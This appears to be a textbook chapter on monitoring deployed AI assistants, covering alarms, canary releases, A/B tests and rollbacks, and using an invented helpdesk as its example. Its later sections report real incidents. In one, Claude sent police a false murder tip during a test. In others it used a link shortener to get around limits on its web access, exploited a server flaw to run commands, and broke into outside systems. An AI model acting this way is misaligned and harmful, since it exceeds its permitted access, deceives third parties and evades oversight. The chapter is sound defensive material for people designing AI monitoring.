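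Even if errors are confirmed to cluster on tickets with forwarded emails, the emails may not be the cause, because customers who forward old emails may also have more complicated problems. *TRUE* (2026), a framework for explaining language models' reasoning errors, tests causes by adding a suspected feature to problems the model had solved and removing or simplifying it in problems the model had failed. The helpdesk can do the same by adding an old email to 100 correctly filed tickets and deleting the old email from 100 misfiled ones. It should also rerun both sets unchanged, because the assistant may give a different answer the second time.

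Suppose deleting the old email corrects 64 of the 100 errors, while simply rerunning the system corrects nine. Adding an old email makes 21 of the correct answers wrong, while a rerun makes two wrong. The old email probably causes a little over half of the errors in the cluster. Reviewers need to check that the edits haven't changed the right answer, since a customer who wrote only "see below" has no question left once the email is deleted.

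The cause may also lie outside the model. For the Portuguese tickets from the phone app, engineers could compare the text the assistant received, which is in the interaction record, with the message the customer wrote. They might find that the Portuguese version of the app passes on only the first line, which is often just a greeting such as "Bom dia". Staff see the whole message, so they correct many of the resulting mistakes. If the same model files the full messages as well as any others, the engineers know to repair the app, since training the model on more Portuguese would not fix the fault.

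## Detecting a change and deciding what to do about it

Once engineers have repaired the Portuguese version of the phone app, they will want to know quickly if it or anything else breaks. Nobody can check every signal by hand every day, so the team sets alarms, which are rules that alert someone when a signal changes more than it usually would by chance.

### Setting the limits

About 6,600 tickets reach the invented helpdesk each day, and staff normally change the category of 4% of them. Even if the assistant stays the same, the daily rate will vary by luck. Its standard deviation, the usual measure of that variation, is:

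√[rate × (1 − rate) ÷ tickets] = √(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 6,600) = 0.0024, or 0.24 percentage points

Teams often set the limits three standard deviations either side of the normal rate, here at 3.3% and 4.7%. The rate would fall outside these limits by chance about once a year. With limits of two standard deviations, the team would get a false alarm about every three weeks.

The formula treats tickets as independent, which they often aren't. One outage can bring in 200 similar tickets that the assistant misfiles in the same way, and Mondays may differ from Fridays. The team should therefore also check how much the daily rate has varied over the past few months. If its standard deviation was 0.35 points, the limits should be about 3% and 5%. As with repeat messages, the team should count only changes made within a fixed time, such as a day after exposure.

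Daily limits are poor at catching small, lasting changes. If the rate rose to 4.4% and stayed there, it would exceed the 4.7% limit on only about one day in ten. A weekly average varies less, so its upper limit is about 4.3%, and the same rise would exceed it in nine weeks out of ten. To catch slow deterioration, the team should compare each week with a fixed period, such as the month of the last audit. A rate that rises by 0.1 percentage points a week never looks unusual compared with the week before, but after ten weeks it has gone from 4% to 5%.

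The lower limit deserves as much attention as the upper one, since a sudden fall in reversals may mean that the category menu has stopped working or that staff have stopped checking. But each extra alarm increases the number of false alarms. With 50 independent signals and limits of three standard deviations, at least one signal would set off a false alarm on about one day in eight.

An alarm can be broken. *Testing in Production* suggests deliberately making a model worse to check whether the monitoring detects it. The helpdesk could start more gently by adding 150 fake reversals to a copy of one day's log. That would raise the reversal rate to about 6%, which should trigger a message to an engineer if the alarm works.

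### Releasing to a few users first

In a canary release, a company gives a new version to a small share of users. If the quality measures get worse, the software automatically restores the old version; otherwise, it extends the new one in steps to everyone. The danger is that a small group produces little data. A release to 5% of the helpdesk's traffic covers only 330 tickets a day, so the limits must be much wider. Suppose the new version raises the reversal rate from 4% to 6%:

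| Days since release | Tickets so far | Upper limit | Chance that the rate so far is above it |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 330 | 7.2% | 20% |
| 2 | 660 | 6.3% | 40% |
| 3 | 990 | 5.9% | 55% |
| 7 | 2,310 | 5.2% | 94% |

The expected rate of 6% stays within the limits for two days and passes them on the third, though with bad luck the alarm might take a week. If the company released the new version to everyone, the alarm would almost certainly sound on the first day, but by then staff would have made about 130 extra corrections, compared with 20 over three days of the canary release.

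The software should assign the 5% at random and keep each user in the same group, by calculating the group from the user's ID. If enthusiasts volunteer instead, they may be more forgiving than other users. Engineers should also compare the canary group with users of the old version over the same days. If reversals rise in both groups, something other than the release is probably responsible.

### The order of diagnosis

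When an alarm sounds, it is usually better to check first for causes that are quick to rule out and would make the evidence about other causes unreliable, before investigating the model. For example, if the software has started recording each reversal twice, studying the assistant's mistakes won't explain the increase.

| Possible cause | What to check | Example at the helpdesk |
|---|---|---|
| Logging fault | Do the counts agree with the ticketing software's own records? | An update logs every change twice |
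| Interface change | Did the rate change when a new screen appeared, with the same model? | A one-click button makes changing a category easier |
| Different users or inputs | Has the rate changed within each kind of ticket, or only the mixture? | A new product brings in unfamiliar questions |
| Model change | Does the old version do better on the same saved tickets? | A shorter prompt leaves out a category's definition |
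| Change in the world | Has the right answer to the same question changed? | The company shortens its refund period |

A change in the mix of tickets can easily be mistaken for a fall in quality. Suppose 90% of tickets are routine, with a reversal rate of 3%, and 10% are about recent products, with a rate of 13%. The overall rate is 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 13%, or 4%. After a product launch, tickets about recent products make up 30% of the total, and the overall rate rises to 0.7 × 3% + 0.3 × 13%, or 6%, even though the assistant is no worse at either kind. To check for this, an analyst weights the new rate for each kind of ticket by its old share, which here gives 4% again. The company still has a problem, because more of its customers now ask questions that the assistant handles badly.

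"Model" should cover everything between the request and the answer, including the prompt, the servers and their software. For changes in the world, engineers need the dated list of changes in policy and staffing. Rerunning saved tickets won't help, because the saved answers are out of date.

Two causes can also occur together, so finding a logging fault doesn't rule out the others. Engineers should correct the count and check whether the alarm would still have gone off.

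### Shadow runs, randomised comparisons and holdouts

A canary release is mainly a way to limit damage. To find out whether a new version is better, the team has other methods.

One is shadow execution, in which the old and new models both categorize every ticket but staff see only the old model's choice. Reviewers can then concentrate on the tickets where the two disagree. Suppose the models disagree on 300 tickets in a day, and reviewers find that the new model was right on 170, the old one on 90 and neither on 40. The new model made 80 fewer errors, an improvement of 1.2 points, and no customer was exposed to its mistakes.

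The reviewers' verdicts matter because, if engineers treated the final category on each ticket as correct, the old model would get credit for every error that staff had missed. A shadow run can't show how people would react to the new model's outputs. It works even less well for agents, because each step depends on the result of the one before. For example, a shadow agent that can't send an email won't receive a reply to use in its next step.

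A randomised comparison, or A/B test, shows the two versions to different people chosen by chance. Any later difference between the groups that is too large to be luck is then due to the version. This is the best way to learn whether a new model saves staff time or reduces repeat messages. With traffic split evenly, the helpdesk could detect in a day that reversals had risen from 4% to 6%, but would need about 12 days to detect a rise to 4.4%. Detection is harder when the groups are very unequal in size. In an example from Wu and Kästner's teaching slides, 2,158 users of an old recommendation model stayed on a site for an average of 3 minutes 13 seconds, and ten users of the new one stayed for an average of 3 minutes 24 seconds. Ten people are too few to show that the new model had any effect.

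People in the two groups can also influence each other. If staff learn from the new model's drafts how to explain refunds more clearly, they may do the same on tickets where the old model wrote the draft. The difference between the versions will then look smaller than it is. Assigning whole teams to one version reduces this problem but leaves fewer units to compare.

Canary releases, shadow runs and version comparisons can show that each version of an assistant beats the last, but not whether staff would do better without one. Testing that requires a holdout, a group kept without the feature. The helpdesk could extend its test of hidden drafts by switching the whole assistant off for a random 5% of tickets for six months. If staff spent an average of 8.5 minutes on each of those tickets and nine on the rest, with no difference in repeat messages, the assistant would be slowing staff down.

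If the assistant is good, a holdout makes some customers wait longer, and people may strongly resist giving up a tool they like, as METR's developers showed. A holdout also measures only the total effect, so the benefit of a category feature could mask the harm from a drafting feature unless the team withheld each separately. It would not detect lasting changes that affect both groups, such as staff forgetting how to file tickets themselves.

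### Three faults in Claude

Anthropic tests changes to its systems with benchmarks, spot checks and releases to small canary groups. None of these methods detected the three infrastructure faults of August 2025.

On August 5, some requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 began going by mistake to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers caused many more requests to be misrouted, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, later ones tended to go there too, so some users got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

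At the helpdesk, 0.8% of a day's tickets is 53. If a fault on one server made the assistant misfile all 53 and staff corrected half, the overall reversal rate would rise by only about 0.4 points, well within the daily limits. Engineers who compared reversal rates by server would see the fault at once, because staff would be changing half the categories from that server. The interaction record should therefore include which server handled each request.

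The second fault came from an error in the settings of some servers on August 25. It caused Claude to occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or make obvious syntax errors in code. Software can catch mistakes like these without a correct answer to compare against, by checking for things that should never appear. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

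The third fault was much harder to find. Claude gives each possible next word a probability, then chooses among the likely ones. New code for this choice, also released on August 25, exposed a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. The bug sometimes excluded the most probable word. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the result could change when engineers switched on their debugging tools. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the bug, but the engineers had removed the workaround because they believed they had solved the original problem.

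Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their complaints from the usual variation and opened an investigation only late in the month. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected the increase to that day's change in traffic. The company says it relied too much on noisy evaluations and had no clear way to link complaints to particular changes. The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made the reports look random.

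Privacy rules slowed the work further. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read users' conversations, particularly ones that users have not sent in as feedback, so the engineers couldn't examine many of the bad answers they needed to reproduce the bugs. A button that lets users share a single conversation is a reasonable compromise, though people who don't know that anything went wrong won't use it.

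Anthropic rolled back the changes behind the second and third faults between September 2 and 12. It included Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it had been unable to reproduce the compiler bug on that model. Its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), marked the incident as resolved on September 17. The company then promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. That may have helped, but its tests still missed the decline in Claude Code the following spring.

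### Harm to people who don't use the product

The people hurt by those faults could complain to Anthropic. On July 18, 2026, a test of Claude Haiku 4.5 affected people who did not know an AI was involved. The model's task was to think up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. Claude submitted a tip falsely claiming to have seen someone matching the description near the scene. The page contained no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

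Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police on October 7. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and that nobody had forwarded it to investigators. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

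The tip was one of several cases that Anthropic disclosed on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had also used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that its owners had protected with a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its own web access. Some cases involved American government websites. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. In September, OpenAI had also disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in its models, according to Fortune.

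None of the signals in the helpdesk example could have revealed the false tip. No user was waiting for an answer, so nobody could ignore the tip, reverse it or give it a thumbs-down. A submitted form would look like a success in a log of completed tasks. The people at risk were detectives, the victim's family and anyone who might have resembled a suspect.

An ordinary product can cause the same kind of harm. Suppose the helpdesk's assistant could file complaints with a delivery company, and it falsely reported that a driver had thrown away a parcel. The driver might lose their job, but every measure would look good because the customer would get a refund and staff would close the ticket.

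Monitoring for such harm has to start with the system's effects on the outside world. The simplest measure is to list every action that changes something outside the company, such as submitting a form, making a payment or sending an email, and to hold the serious ones until a person approves them. A rule that stopped all form submissions on outside websites would have blocked the false tip without the need to judge its content. It would also block harmless searches that use forms, so a team might run the test on copies of websites instead.

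A program can also check actions as they happen. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment, and for unexpected access to the internet. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier might not have stopped the false tip, since Claude was supposed to be on live web pages. After the discovery, Anthropic built further tools that blocked every case the company had described, according to Bot Mutiny. That was an easy test, because the engineers already knew those cases. A fairer one would use kinds of misconduct they had not seen when they built the tools.

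Companies can also search their logs afterwards, but a narrow search can miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers more serious cases, in which Claude broke into outside computer systems during security tests. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It had overlooked another set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, and found a fourth incident there while collecting material for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A quick scan for signs such as web addresses picked out 9.2 million, or 2%, for Claude to read.

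The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is somewhat reassuring, but a method that missed a third of such incidents would still find all four about one time in five. A team could better measure the share of incidents the search misses by planting a few hundred invented transcripts with known misconduct and counting how many it finds.

Outsiders also need a way to complain. The false tip gave no name or contact details, so the police had nothing to lead them to Anthropic. If an agent named its operator and gave an address for reports in every form and email, the people it affected could report problems. The delivery driver should be able to see that an assistant filed the complaint and ask for a person to check it.

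### Rolling back, restricting, fixing or accepting

Alarm limits suit frequent, minor errors, but a single confirmed case of the assistant sending a customer's medical details to a stranger justifies action regardless of the average. For other errors, the decision depends on how much harm would continue while engineers investigate and on the drawbacks of each remedy.

Rolling back, or restoring the previous version, is the best first response when trouble follows a release and the old version worked, because engineers can do it before they know the cause. Rolling back a canary release causes so little disruption that the team can accept more false alarms. With limits of two standard deviations instead of three, the helpdesk would have about a 40% chance of catching the rise to 6% on the first day, up from 20%, but it would also roll back a harmless release about once in 40 days.

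A rollback has to be possible, though. In Kästner's example, the imaginary speech-recognition start-up releases a disastrous update. Its staff spend a long night undoing it, then have to rerun many customers' transcriptions by hand. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the earlier GPT-4o. A team should practise rollbacks during normal working hours and decide in advance who may order one at night.

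Going back to the old version doesn't help when something other than the assistant is causing the problem. For example, no version of the assistant could reliably file tickets from the faulty Portuguese phone app, so the team should restrict the assistant and have staff file the 1,500 affected tickets a month until the app works. Restricting also suits cases where only one kind of action is dangerous. After the website incidents, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it had confirmed that its monitoring catches such behaviour. Some tests can't run while access is off.

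Fixing a fault while the system keeps running makes sense when engineers know the cause, the repair is quick and the fault does little harm in the meantime. For example, if drafts still mention the old refund period, someone can correct the assistant's instructions in ten minutes. The team should test even a small repair on saved tickets and release it gradually, because a repair can make things worse, as happened when Anthropic removed its December workaround.

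Sometimes the team should leave the system alone. Suppose a clearer menu raises reversals from 4% to 4.8%, and an audit finds the same number of errors as before, with fewer left uncorrected. The team should keep the menu and set new limits around 4.8%. It may also accept a real fault. Suppose an old web form causes 30 misfiled tickets a month but will close in six weeks, and the repair would take an engineer a week. The team may skip the repair, but it should name someone to check that the form closes. The company has much less right to accept a fault that harms outsiders such as the delivery driver, who get nothing from the product and had no say in the decision.

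None of these decisions corrects the mistakes the system has already made. If engineers roll back on Tuesday, the tickets it misfiled on Monday are still with the wrong teams. The interaction records show which version handled each ticket, so staff can find the affected tickets, move them and write to the customers who received wrong answers.
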